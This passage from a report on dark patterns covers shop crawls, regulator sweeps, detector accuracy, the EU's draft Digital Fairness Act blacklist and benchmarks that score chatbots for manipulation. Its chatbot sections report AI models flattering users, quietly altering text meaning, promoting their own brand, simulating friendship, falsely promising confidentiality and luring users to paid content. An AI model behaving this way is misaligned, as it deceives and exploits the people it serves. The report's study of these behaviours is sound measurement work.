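Shops often bought these messages from outside companies. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 suppliers of activity notices and found their code on 1,066 of the shops. One supplier had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" that advertised its ability to invent orders. The e-commerce platform Shopify temporarily removed a popular plugin that let shops enter made-up sales. The small number of suppliers may be the study's most useful finding for a regulator, since dealing with 22 companies is far easier than dealing with a thousand shops.

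### What the crawler could not see

The crawler analysed text, so it missed designs that work through colour, size or position, except for 25 cases of visual interference that a researcher noticed because of the words nearby. It visited product, cart and checkout pages, but not home pages or account registration. It never bought anything, so it could not see offers that appear after payment or try to cancel a subscription. The 31 cases of difficult cancellation came from what the shops wrote about cancelling.

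People who use a product by hand find many more dark patterns. Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues, in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (2020), recorded themselves using 240 popular mobile apps for about ten minutes each, then examined the recordings. They found at least one dark pattern in 95% of the apps. Apps and shops differ, but much of the gap between 11% and 95% must come from the method.

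AI agents can now click through a checkout and process screenshots of it, which removes much of this limitation. They still can't check the seller's stock, so they can't tell whether a claim that only two items are left is true.

### Sweeps by regulators

Authorities also search by hand in coordinated sweeps, where officials in many countries check websites for the same things during the same period. In one sweep, with results published in January 2023, the EU's consumer authorities checked 399 online shops for three practices and found at least one of them on 148 sites. Forty-two shops had fake countdown timers, 54 used design or language to direct customers towards certain choices, such as a subscription or more expensive delivery, and 70 hid important information or made it hard to see.

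Two international networks ran parallel sweeps in early 2024. ICPEN, made up of consumer authorities, examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one dark pattern on 76% of them and more than one on 67%. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) examined 1,010 websites and apps for designs that make it harder to protect personal data and found at least one on 97%.

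| Search | Sample | Method | Share with at least one listed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | 11,286 shops | Text crawler, then researchers | 11% |
| EU consumer authorities | 399 shops | Officials looking for three practices | 37% |
| ICPEN | 642 subscription websites and apps | Officials | 76% |
| Di Geronimo and colleagues | 240 mobile apps | Researchers using the apps | 95% |
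| GPEN | 1,010 websites and apps | Officials looking at privacy choices | 97% |

This table is a poor basis for ranking industries. GPEN's officials counted privacy policies that were long or hard to read, and found them on 89% of the sites and apps. Such a policy is a nuisance and may well hide something, but most people wouldn't call it manipulation. With this entry on the list, almost every company fails, so the total is little help in deciding which ones to investigate. The figures for particular designs, such as the 42 fake timers, are more informative.

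### Detectors and false alarms

A sweep takes dozens of officials days to complete, so researchers have tried to automate the labelling as well as the crawling. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) trained classifiers on the texts that Mathur and colleagues had published and on ordinary text from shopping sites. The best classifier labelled 97.5% of the texts correctly.

That result came from a test set with equal numbers of dark patterns and harmless texts. In the Mathur crawl of real shops, fewer than one piece of text in 7,000 was a dark pattern. Even if the figure were one in 1,000, a classifier that is wrong about 2.5% of texts of either kind would produce mostly false alarms. Among 100,000 pieces of text, it would catch about 97 of the 100 dark patterns but also flag about 2,500 harmless texts, so 26 of every 27 flagged texts would be harmless. Such a tool can still save a lot of reading,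 but a regulator could use its output only as a list of places to look, not as grounds for a fine.

Dark patterns are harder to detect in images. AidUI, a detector that Hasan Mansur and colleagues presented in 2023, analyses the text, icons, colours and layout of screenshots. About two thirds of the designs it flagged were real dark patterns, and it found about two thirds of those present. More recent models may well do better on both tasks, but people label the examples used to score any detector, so no detector can be shown to be more reliable than those labels.

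### When two assessors disagree

How far assessors agree when they apply a list is therefore a basic fact about it. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two assessors give the same answer, but this can make their judgments look more consistent than they are. If dark patterns are rare, two people who almost always answer "no" will agree on nearly everything, even if they never flag the same screen. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

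Suppose two assessors label 100 screens. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60, and each says yes to 30 in all. They disagree about the other 20, so their raw agreement is 0.80. If each had handed out 30 yeses at random, both would have said yes to a share of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and no to a share of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes the agreement expected by chance 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

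kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these assessors were about halfway between the two. They agreed on only half of the 40 screens that at least one of them flagged.

Mathur and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.74 for the 200 groups that two researchers had labelled. That is good by the usual conventions, but lower than the 0.87 to 1 for the Chinese loot box disclosures, which are easier to recognise than misleading sentences. Both researchers were trained, had studied the same literature and could visit the websites. They labelled only groups that one researcher had already picked out as suspicious, so the kappa does not show whether a second person would have picked the same 1,768 groups from the original 10,277.

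Two teams can each be consistent and still disagree if they define an entry differently. Mathur and colleagues counted a question as a trick if a shop said it wanted to send marketing emails and customers had to tick a box to prevent it. They did not count boxes whose text began with the refusal, such as "Please tick here to opt out", because customers are less likely to miss those. Gray and colleagues did count them. Mathur and colleagues found nine trick questions with their narrower definition, and the wider one would have added 23. Training would not remove this difference, so a legislator has to settle it in the wording.

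### The ten designs in the Digital Fairness Act

Since 2005, EU consumer law has had a blacklist of practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove that a listed practice affected anyone's decision. The proposed Digital Fairness Act keeps the existing entries and adds a part for deceptive interface design, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

*EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the new part would have ten entries. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* summarised them from that draft two days before the Commission published its proposal, so the official wording may differ. The table uses that summary and sorts the entries by what an assessor would need in order to find a violation.

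| Design on the draft blacklist | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Preset options that add products or quantities | The screen |
| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | The screen |
| Confusing double negatives | The screen |
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | The whole sequence |
| Hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal | The whole sequence |
| Repeated low-stock warnings during checkout | The whole sequence |
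| Constant pressure to change a choice already made | The whole sequence |
| Wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative | The whole sequence, and sometimes facts about the business |
| False or unfounded statements about a product's availability or popularity | Facts about the business |
| Misleading notifications implying that someone has contacted the user | Facts about the business |

The first three suit a crawler best. A program can find nearly all the boxes that are already ticked when a page loads by reading the page's code. Shaming language takes more judgement. "No thanks, I like paying full price" is plainly covered, but "No thanks, continue without insurance" might be a neutral description or a small nudge, depending on who reads it.

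To check for the next group of designs, an assessor has to act as a customer from beginning to end. If signing up takes two screens and cancelling takes nine, the assessor can compare the two without first deciding how many screens are reasonable. But the draft prohibits only a disproportionate difference, and some difference may be justified, for example if the company has to check that the person cancelling owns the account. The limit on "constant pressure" is also unclear. One reminder is surely harmless and ten are not, so the authorities or courts would have to set the limit somewhere in between.

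For the last two entries, the wording on the screen isn't enough to identify a violation. "Only two left" is useful information if it is true, so the draft prohibits only false or unfounded statements. This protects honest sellers, but it means that an outsider can't prove a violation from a screenshot alone. Mathur and colleagues, who listed low-stock messages whether or not they were true, counted 632 of them but could show falsity in only 17 cases.

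An assessor can sometimes check whether a claim is false by controlling the facts. If a new account has no contacts and nobody knows it exists, a notification that a friend has sent it a message must be false. Assessors can't control stock levels in the same way unless they buy the whole supply. For claims about stock, the word "unfounded" may matter more than "false", if authorities take it to mean that a seller must have evidence for the claim. A shop with a real stock system could produce that evidence in minutes, but a shop that generates its figures at random would have none. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) wants companies to keep logs of their design decisions and run fairness tests to show that they comply, and the consumer federation BEUC (2026) also wants the burden of proof to fall on businesses.

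The draft would apparently prohibit repeated low-stock warnings even when they are true. The seller could mention the shortage but could not keep mentioning it while the customer is paying. This rule is easier to check than a ban on false claims, and customers lose very little information. It is probably the better model for list entries where repetition or timing causes most of the harm.

### Keeping the list up to date

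Researchers knew of at least eight of the ten designs by 2019. Hard cancellation, hidden charges, extra products in the basket, shaming and trick questions correspond to types that Brignull had named. Gray and colleagues had described nagging, and Mathur and colleagues had counted scarcity messages. If the Act takes full effect by 2030, as planned, researchers will have known about most of the designs on its list for at least a decade.

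Companies can also evade a list by designing around its exact wording. A separate rule in the proposal, for example, allows a free trial to become a paid subscription only if the customer confirms this at the end of the trial. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, welcomed the rule but noted that it does not cover trials for a token price of one euro (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*). A company could therefore charge one euro and skip the confirmation. The proposal does prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules, but it is unclear whether charging a euro undermines the free-trial rule or merely falls outside it.

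The Commission wants to make the list easier to change. Only the EU's legislature can amend the 2005 blacklist. Under the new Act, the Commission could add or modify deceptive designs by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself within limits set by the original law. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Digital Fairness Act* that this would extend the list without reopening the law. The Parliament and the member states could still object to an addition, but they would not have to negotiate it line by line.

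The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog foresees a legal difficulty with new entries, because the EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only non-essential matters. A new entry would make a practice illegal for every trader in the Union without proof of its effect, which looks like a fairly essential decision. The Commission can reply that the Act already prohibits manipulative interfaces in general terms, so an entry only specifies what the legislature has decided. This argument seems convincing for a variation on a listed design, but less so for something new, such as the first entry to prohibit a true statement.

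Sibony and colleagues, by contrast, welcome the power but consider it too narrow, because it covers only digital practices and not the rest of the blacklist. If a trick moved from an app to a sales counter, banning it there would require new legislation.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed a new act, arguing that EU consumer law is based on principles so that it can adapt without constant revision. This argument has some merit, and the Commission's own review concluded that the principles had worked well. But the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the same review found gaps and legal uncertainty. An honest company that wants to know whether it may show a countdown timer gets more help from a specific entry on a list of banned designs than from a duty to be fair. Specific entries also help an authority with a small staff, which can check many shops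 for pre-ticked boxes in the time it takes to argue one case on principle.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) raise a problem that faster updates would not solve. They argue that manipulative designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and of how much more companies know than their customers. The purchase-maximising algorithm that Noggle discusses, for example, would tend to find effective tricks that are not yet on the list. The company could find new tricks just by leaving the algorithm running, but the Commission would have to notice and describe each one and adopt an act against it.

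## Scoring chatbot conversations against a list

Researchers have applied the list method to chatbots. They send a model a fixed set of prompts and check each answer against a written description of a dark pattern. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another language model, called a model judge, labels most of them. The results therefore depend on the prompts and the judge as well as on the wording of the list.

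### Six categories and 660 prompts

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, adapted three categories from earlier work on dark patterns and added three for language models.

| Category | What counts as a case | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Making the chatbot's own company or product look better than its rivals | A question about the best chatbot available today |
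| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship | A plea for company from someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | A claim that evidence for a flat Earth is growing |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person, or something else other than a chatbot | A question about whether it is an empathetic person |
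| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | A request to correct the grammar of a sentence calling traditional news outlets obsolete |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or harmful content | A request for an essay in which a doctor recommends starvation diets |

Kran and colleagues wrote a description of each category and some prompts by hand. They then had language models produce more prompts in the same style, reviewed the results and reworded some. This gave them 660 prompts, an average of 110 per category. They also measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, to make sure they had not collected the same question many times.

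DarkBench put every prompt to 14 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and collected one answer per model. When a user asked for a friendly chat every day, Meta's Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus replied that it enjoyed nice conversations but could not commit to daily talks or form an ongoing relationship. Three other models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then labelled all 9,240 answers.

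### The same answers, three different rates

DarkBench's headline result is that 48% of the answers contained the dark pattern that the prompt tested for. That figure matches GPT-4o's labels. For the same answers, the rate was 43% with Gemini as the judge and 32% with Claude.

| Category | GPT-4o judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 79% | 66% | 49% | 0.42 to 0.56 |
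| User retention | 77% | 73% | 49% | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Harmful generation | 55% | 50% | 56% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | 35% | 40% | 18% | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Brand bias | 29% | 19% | 15% | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 8% | 4% | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| All categories | 48% | 43% | 32% | 0.70 to 0.75 |

The most common dark pattern differs by judge. GPT-4o flags sneaking most often, Gemini flags user retention, and Claude flags harmful generation.

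Three people labelled 1,680 of the answers to check the judges' labels. Overall agreement between the judges and the people was fairly high (kappas of 0.70 to 0.75), largely because they hardly ever disagreed about harmful generation. Agreement was only moderate for sneaking and brand bias, which are much closer to what most people mean by manipulation.

Kran and colleagues also report the share of human-marked cases that each judge caught. Combined with the other agreement figures, this implies that people found a dark pattern in roughly 35% of the answers. GPT-4o caught 96% of those cases, but it also flagged about a fifth of the answers that people had passed, which raised its total to nearly half. The Claude judge rarely flagged an answer that people had passed, but it missed about a fifth of the cases they had marked. So 48% is probably too high, even for these prompts.

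A judge can make many errors in a single category, such as brand bias. People marked brand bias in about 14% of the answers. GPT-4o caught 90% of those cases, but roughly 60% of its flags fell on answers that people had not marked.

The comparison between companies is more reliable. GPT-4o scored Anthropic's four models between 30% and 36%, and every other model between 48% and 61%. The other two judges gave lower figures but also placed all four Anthropic models below the other ten. One of the judges was Anthropic's own model, but the result doesn't depend on it, because its competitors' models produced the same order. Kran and colleagues did find possible favouritism in the Gemini judge, which was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models.

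Models from different companies sometimes scored very differently in the same category. GPT-4o, which labelled the answers, found brand bias in 64% of GPT-4's answers and 1% of Mistral 7B's. Kran and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may have fewer strengths to promote. If so, a low score for brand bias may reflect a company's position in the market rather than restraint.

### Newer models and a changed yardstick

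In 2026, Liu, Jing and colleagues published *DarkBench+*, which extended the benchmark to ten categories and 2,088 prompts. They wrote the prompts in Chinese and translated them into English. One new category, asymmetry abuse, covers cases where a chatbot exploits a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Another, substantive evasion, covers cases where a chatbot appears to answer a difficult question but avoids it.

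Two more categories apply only to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. "Credibility hijacking" means using those steps to make the answer look more reliable than it is. "Sophistry" means reaching a misleading conclusion through fallacies or selective evidence. These are sensible additions, because a long chain of plausible steps can persuade someone who would have questioned a bare assertion.

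Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models and decided each label by majority vote among three model judges. On average, the models showed the dark pattern in 28.2% of answers in Chinese and 28.9% in English. The table gives the overall rates for some better-known models.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 18% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3 | 19% | 19% |
| Grok 3 | 28% | 26% |
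| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 28% |
| Kimi K2 | 36% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 44% |

The fall in the average rate from 48% in DarkBench to 29% in DarkBench+ may reflect new prompts and judges rather than better models. Llama 3 70B, an open model whose published weights don't change, appears in both benchmarks. On the same six categories in English, its rate fell from 61% to about 32%, and for anthropomorphism alone it fell from 60% to 0%. The new prompts and judges therefore account for a drop at least as large as the fall in the average.

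Another difference is that Liu and colleagues left out answers in which a model refused for safety reasons. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 80, answers ten harmlessly and complies with the other ten. It produced harmful content in 10% of cases, but leaving out the refusals raises its score to 50%. This makes cautious models look worse than they are, particularly on harmful generation.

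User retention was the most common category, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. Some models behaved differently in the two languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall rate was almost nine percentage points lower in English than in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3's was seven points higher. An EU regulator therefore couldn't assume that a chatbot tested in English would behave the same way in Polish.

Turning reasoning on made little difference to the ordinary categories. In the four models tested both ways, it lowered overall rates by 0.3 to 2.5 points. On the categories written for reasoning models, the average was about 27%, but a single figure for "manipulative reasoning" would hide wide variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 50% for credibility hijacking but only about 6% for sophistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 scored low for credibility hijacking and above 30% for sophistry.

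The newest models in DarkBench+ date from mid-2025. Companies have replaced most of them since, so the scores describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

### Recognising manipulation and practising it

A chatbot that recognises manipulation in someone else's text may still manipulate its own users. In *DarkPatterns-LLM*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025) test only recognition. Their dataset has 401 examples, each with a user's request, a harmful answer, a safe alternative and an expert's explanation. They showed six models the harmful answers and asked whether each was safe and what kind of harm it involved.

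Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with a weighted accuracy of 89.7%, and Qwen-2.5-72B came last with 71.8%. The models did best on physical harm, with an average of 84.3%, and worst on harm to autonomy, with 71.4%. Harm to autonomy, which covers deception and coercive persuasion, is the category closest to manipulation. If these models served as judges, they would be least accurate on the category a regulator most needed them to assess.

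A high score on Asif and colleagues' main measure, the "Manipulation Resistance Index", is evidence only that a model recognizes manipulation, though they treat it as evidence that the model resists manipulation. GPT-4 came second on this test, with 86.4%, but in DarkBench the GPT-4o judge found dark patterns in about half of GPT-4's answers.

The test is also an incomplete measure of recognition, because the models never had to classify the safe alternatives. A model that labelled every text "unsafe" would have made no mistakes in judging whether texts were safe, although it would still have had to name the kind of harm. Nobody can therefore calculate how often a model would label a safe text "unsafe". Asif and colleagues could easily fix this, since the dataset already contains a safe answer for each request.

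### What users take for ordinary help

Benchmarks cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to list. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) tried to draw up a fuller list. They went through earlier catalogues of dark patterns, kept the entries that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. Their list has 37 patterns in five areas: collecting data, misleading users about facts or about the chatbot, prolonging use, simulating a relationship and selling.

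Some of the chatbot behaviour that Joshi and colleagues list is hard to defend. When a tester wanted to share a secret, Meta's chatbot promised not to "tell a soul", although company staff may have access to conversations. The companion app Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid subscription. In other examples the chatbot may just have been doing its job. When a tester asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a certain style of room, both asked for the room's dimensions, which a furniture shop would also need. Joshi and colleagues list this as "privacy Zuckering", which means getting people to reveal more than they intended, but they accept that such questions can be helpful.

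The list describes patterns that could occur and does not measure how often they do. For example, Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies show advertisements to chatbot users at vulnerable moments, but included the pattern because chatbots make it easy. They also distinguish patterns that companies should always avoid, such as playing on a user's emotions, from features such as role-play that may be fine if users choose them. An assessor could not judge these optional features from a transcript alone, because words that deceive one user may be part of a game that another user requested.

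People and lists can classify the same reply very differently, as a study by Shi and colleagues shows. The researchers based their list of eleven patterns on earlier literature and 482 reported incidents. In the study, 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 compared pairs of manipulative and neutral answers, and an interviewer asked them whether either answer felt manipulative.

| Pattern in the manipulative answer | Participants who recognised it |
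|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 of 34 |
| Favouring a brand | 31 of 34 |
| Pretending to professional authority | 29 of 34 |
| Padding the conversation | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Hiding where information came from | 15 of 34 |

On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the eleven patterns. Their ratings of their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict how many they recognised.

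Participants saw rather blatant examples of the patterns at the top of the table. In the intimacy scenario, a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned the conversation sexual with a 14-year-old, so participants may have been objecting to abuse, not manipulation. In the brand scenario, a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products and prices. Participants in an earlier experiment had struggled to notice advertising that a chatbot worked smoothly into its replies, so the 31 out of 34 result probably reflects how clumsy this advertisement was.

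Flattery was harder to notice because people expect a chatbot to be pleasant. In one scenario, the chatbot guessed that the user had a very high IQ, and a participant said they would have believed it. In another, it congratulated a user on giving up medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" and only felt deceived after reading the neutral answer, which suggested talking to a doctor. This suggests that test designers could help judges by showing them a neutral answer alongside the one being judged, so they don't have to imagine what a fair answer would look like.

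Participants still preferred the manipulative answer in 18% of the cases where they had recognised it as manipulative, and in almost a third of those involving flattery. Complaints and satisfaction scores would therefore miss much of what a list forbids. Flattery seems harmless when an adult asks an idle question about IQ, sees through the compliment and enjoys it, but not when it encourages someone to stop taking medicine.

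### The EU's ten designs in conversation

Legislators wrote the EU's proposed blacklist with shops and apps in mind, but five of the ten designs in the leaked draft could occur in any chatbot conversation. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Design on the draft blacklist | Counterpart in a conversation | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | Telling a user that staying on the free plan would be a mistake | Any chatbot |
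| Constant pressure to change a choice already made | Returning to an upgrade that the user has declined | Any chatbot |
| Wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative | Claiming that only the paid plan can do something the free plan also does | Any chatbot |
| False or unfounded statements about availability or popularity | Inventing the number of people who chose a product | Any chatbot |
| Confusing double negatives | Asking whether the user would rather not stop the renewal | Any chatbot |
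| Hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal | Recommending a trial without mentioning that it renews at a price | Chatbots that sell or advise on purchases |
| Repeated low-stock warnings during checkout | Mentioning the same shortage in every message | Chatbots that sell |
| Preset options that add products or quantities | Adding insurance to an order unless the user objects | Chatbots that place orders |
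| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | Opening an account after one message but asking five questions before closing it | Chatbots that manage accounts |
| Misleading notifications implying that someone has contacted the user | An alert on the user's phone that looks like a message from a friend | Outside the conversation |

Kran and colleagues also compared their categories with 16 web designs from Brignull's catalogue. They considered four covered, three partly covered and nine not covered. They left out confirmshaming, one of the nine, because chatbots rarely manipulated emotions in that way. A year later, Joshi and colleagues pointed to companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Fake urgency and hidden subscriptions were also among the nine, and both become much more relevant once a chatbot handles purchases.

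To test for constant pressure, an assessor could have a simulated customer decline an upgrade, ask not to hear about it again and continue with another task for 30 messages. The assessor would then count how often the chatbot mentioned the upgrade. This is almost as simple as counting pop-ups on a website, and it doesn't require the assessor to judge the chatbot's tone.

Refusals are harder to score. When a shop tells customers that they are wrong to turn down insurance, its motive is fairly obvious. But a chatbot may have good reason to tell a user that refusing a medical test is a mistake, and it may be right to repeat this if the user has misunderstood the risk. A direct translation of the blacklist would prohibit this advice. To allow it, the rule would have to cover only choices in which the provider or an advertiser has a stake, such as buying, subscribing, sharing data or continuing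 to chat. That would protect honest health advice, but it would miss a chatbot that pushes users towards a political view from which its provider earns nothing.

### Categories that do not belong

Harmful generation is a poor fit for a benchmark of manipulation. If someone asks for an essay in favour of starvation diets and the chatbot writes it, the essay may be dangerous, and the user might use it to manipulate other people, but the chatbot has not tricked or pressured the user. Companies should test for harmful generation, and they already do so as part of safety testing.

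Removing the category lowers the DarkBench average only from 48% to 47% on GPT-4o's labels, but it changes comparisons between models. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3 Opus overall, but only about seven points higher on the remaining five categories. More than half of the gap came from Claude's greater tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is desirable but has little to do with manipulation.

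Anthropomorphism is a closer case. Kran and colleagues defend including it because human-like behaviour can create an illusion of empathy and encourage excessive trust, though they also cite evidence that it comforts lonely people. On the trickery view, the test is whether it induces a false belief. A chatbot that sincerely assures a confused user that it is a woman with an apartment is deceiving that user, but a role-playing character can talk about its childhood without deceiving the user who set up the game. A narrower category would cover false statements about the chatbot's nature, abilities or experiences in reply to someone who really wants to know, and would exclude ordinary phrases such as "happy to help".

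User retention raises the same problem more sharply, because its rates are so high in both benchmarks. The judge has to decide whether the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, and many of the prompts come from people who ask for a friend. The judge can easily count a kind reply to a lonely person as a dark pattern and pass a cold one. Kindness may be part of a strategy to keep people talking, but to find out, a tester would have to look for more specific behavior, such as discouraging the user from calling a real friend or objecting when the user wants to leave.

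The case for including sneaking and brand bias on the list is stronger. A user who asks for help with grammar does not expect the model to change the opinion in the text, and may not notice if it does. But borderline cases are hard to score. If a model changes "obsolete" to "increasingly outdated", some assessors will see a distortion and others a reasonable edit, which may explain the low kappas. A second model could compare the original sentence with the edited one and rate how strongly each states the opinion, without having to decide what counts as manipulative.

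### When most answers are harmless

If 5% of a chatbot's answers are manipulative, 1,000 answers include 50 manipulative ones and 950 harmless ones. A judge that classifies 90% of each group correctly flags 45 of the manipulative answers and 95 of the harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged answers, or 32%, are manipulative.

The same judge would look far more accurate on a benchmark. If 35% of the answers were manipulative, roughly the share that people found in DarkBench, about 83% of its flags would be correct. A judge with the error rates that DarkBench implies for GPT-4o would be right in only about one flag in five if 5% of the answers were manipulative.

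A regulator who only wants to know the overall rate can correct for these errors:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

In the example this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true rate. But the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that were 12% instead of 10%, the same 140 flags would give an estimate of about 2.6%, roughly half the true rate. The error rates also have to be measured on the kind of conversation being tested, because a judge that is accurate on questions about a flat Earth may be inaccurate on a long conversation about a divorce.

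Correcting the overall rate does not identify the false flags, and an authority that wants to fine a company needs individual cases. It could pass the 140 flagged answers to a second judge with the same accuracy. If the two judges made their mistakes independently, about 50 answers would still be flagged, 81% of them correctly. Model judges probably do not err independently, since they learn from similar text and may rely on the same cues to detect manipulation. Human reviewers would be better for this step, and 140 answers are few enough for them to read.

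### Prompts that invite the behaviour

Kran and colleagues wrote adversarial prompts for DarkBench, designed to bring out each dark pattern. The 48% in DarkBench measures how models respond to such prompts, so it is useful for comparing models but provides little evidence of how often users meet a dark pattern on a normal day. The 11% from Mathur and colleagues is an estimate of how common dark patterns are, because their crawler visited ordinary pages at 11,000 shops.

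Each test also ends after a single answer, so it cannot detect pressure to change a decision, which requires the user to decide something and the chatbot to bring it up again. It would also miss a chatbot that spends ten messages building trust and recommends a product in the eleventh. Simulated users could hold longer conversations, but one that never gets bored or annoyed may give a chatbot more chances to manipulate it than a real person would.

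The tested models were also not quite the same as the products people use, because companies add hidden instructions to their chatbots and Kran and colleagues had no access to them. An instruction to keep users engaged or to mention a premium plan could change the results substantially. Testers could include these instructions by using ordinary consumer accounts, but they would have to repeat each conversation several times because a consumer chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice.

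Real conversations would show how common a behaviour is, and companies already hold billions of them. People could read a random sample without using a model judge. If the true rate is around 5%, a sample of about 1,800 answers would estimate it to within one percentage point. The sample is hard to get because the conversations are private, and the company has to agree to share them or a regulator has to compel it. A company could remove names and let independent reviewers read the sample on its premises, but they could not tell from a transcript whether an advertiser had paid for a recommendation.

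## Legal tests based on distorted choice

A list of banned designs cannot cover tricks that nobody has described yet, so legislators usually add a general clause that defines manipulation by its effect on a decision. Under such a clause, a practice is unlawful if it interferes with people's judgement and leads them to choose something they would not otherwise have chosen. Companies cannot easily design around this rule, because any new trick that works will tend to meet the definition. However, an authority has to establish what a person would have chosen without the influence, which nobody can observe directly.

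### Impaired judgement and a different decision

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), better known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, contains the main general clause in EU consumer law. The clause prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence, roughly the care a customer can expect from an honest trader, and that materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour or are likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to take a decision about a product that they "would not have taken otherwise".

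Suppose a hotel website tells a visitor that one room is left when there are forty. The notice impairs the decision because the visitor weighs a risk that does not exist. It also changes the decision if the visitor books at once instead of comparing prices. The definition requires both effects, so it is not met if the visitor would have booked the same room at the same moment anyway. An accurate warning about a noisy bar downstairs might change just as many bookings, but it does not impair the decision because it leaves visitors better informed. The definition therefore does not cover most honest persuasion.

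The directive also has separate clauses for misleading practices and for aggressive ones, which include harassment and undue influence. The two clauses correspond fairly well to the philosophers' categories of trickery and pressure. Both depend on whether the average consumer would have decided differently. Courts interpret "decision" broadly. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop counts, so a shop can break the law by advertising a laptop it does not have, even if the people it attracts buy nothing.

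An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to distort consumers' choices, so it doesn't need to find a customer whose choice was changed. The directive's preamble adds that the average consumer test is not a statistical test and that courts should use their own judgement. This makes cases easier to bring, but a judge usually has to estimate what the consumer would have chosen without the practice. Two judges can disagree about the same screen, and consumer law has no measure of agreement like Cohen's kappa to show how often they do.

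The estimate depends on the definition of the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" according to Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024). Many dark patterns work on people who are tired, hurried or distracted, so a company can argue that a circumspect customer would have noticed the small print.

An Italian case raised the question of how far the legal concept of the average consumer should allow for ordinary weaknesses. The lender Compass Banca offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian authority objected that customers might think they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. The Italian court asked whether the concept of the average consumer should go beyond *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory (Hinrichs and De Hert,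 2025).

In November 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, but did not treat every joint offer of a loan and insurance as unfair. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, reads the judgment as allowing courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, points to a passage in the judgment under which a practice escapes the ban if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". An authority can therefore rely on research on how framing affects typical buyers, but must still argue that the framing mattered in the case before it.

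### When the benchmark changes

If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark is the average member of that group. The directive also protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. A countdown timer that is lawful in an office furniture shop can therefore be unlawful in a game with many child players.

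In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games EUR 1.125 million over the item shop in its shooting game Fortnite. The shop used phrases such as "Get it now" and countdown timers that did not always show when an offer really ended. The authority judged the shop by its effect on children, who find time pressure harder to resist than adults do. Epic disputed the decision.

Foreseeability could matter even more for chatbots, because users often describe problems such as loneliness or debt in detail, while an online shop has to infer them from clicks. If a user has just told a chatbot that her husband died last month, the provider can hardly argue that her vulnerability was unforeseeable. However, the directive refers to clearly identifiable groups, and it is unclear whether people who have told a chatbot that they are grieving would count as one.

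### Similar clauses in other laws

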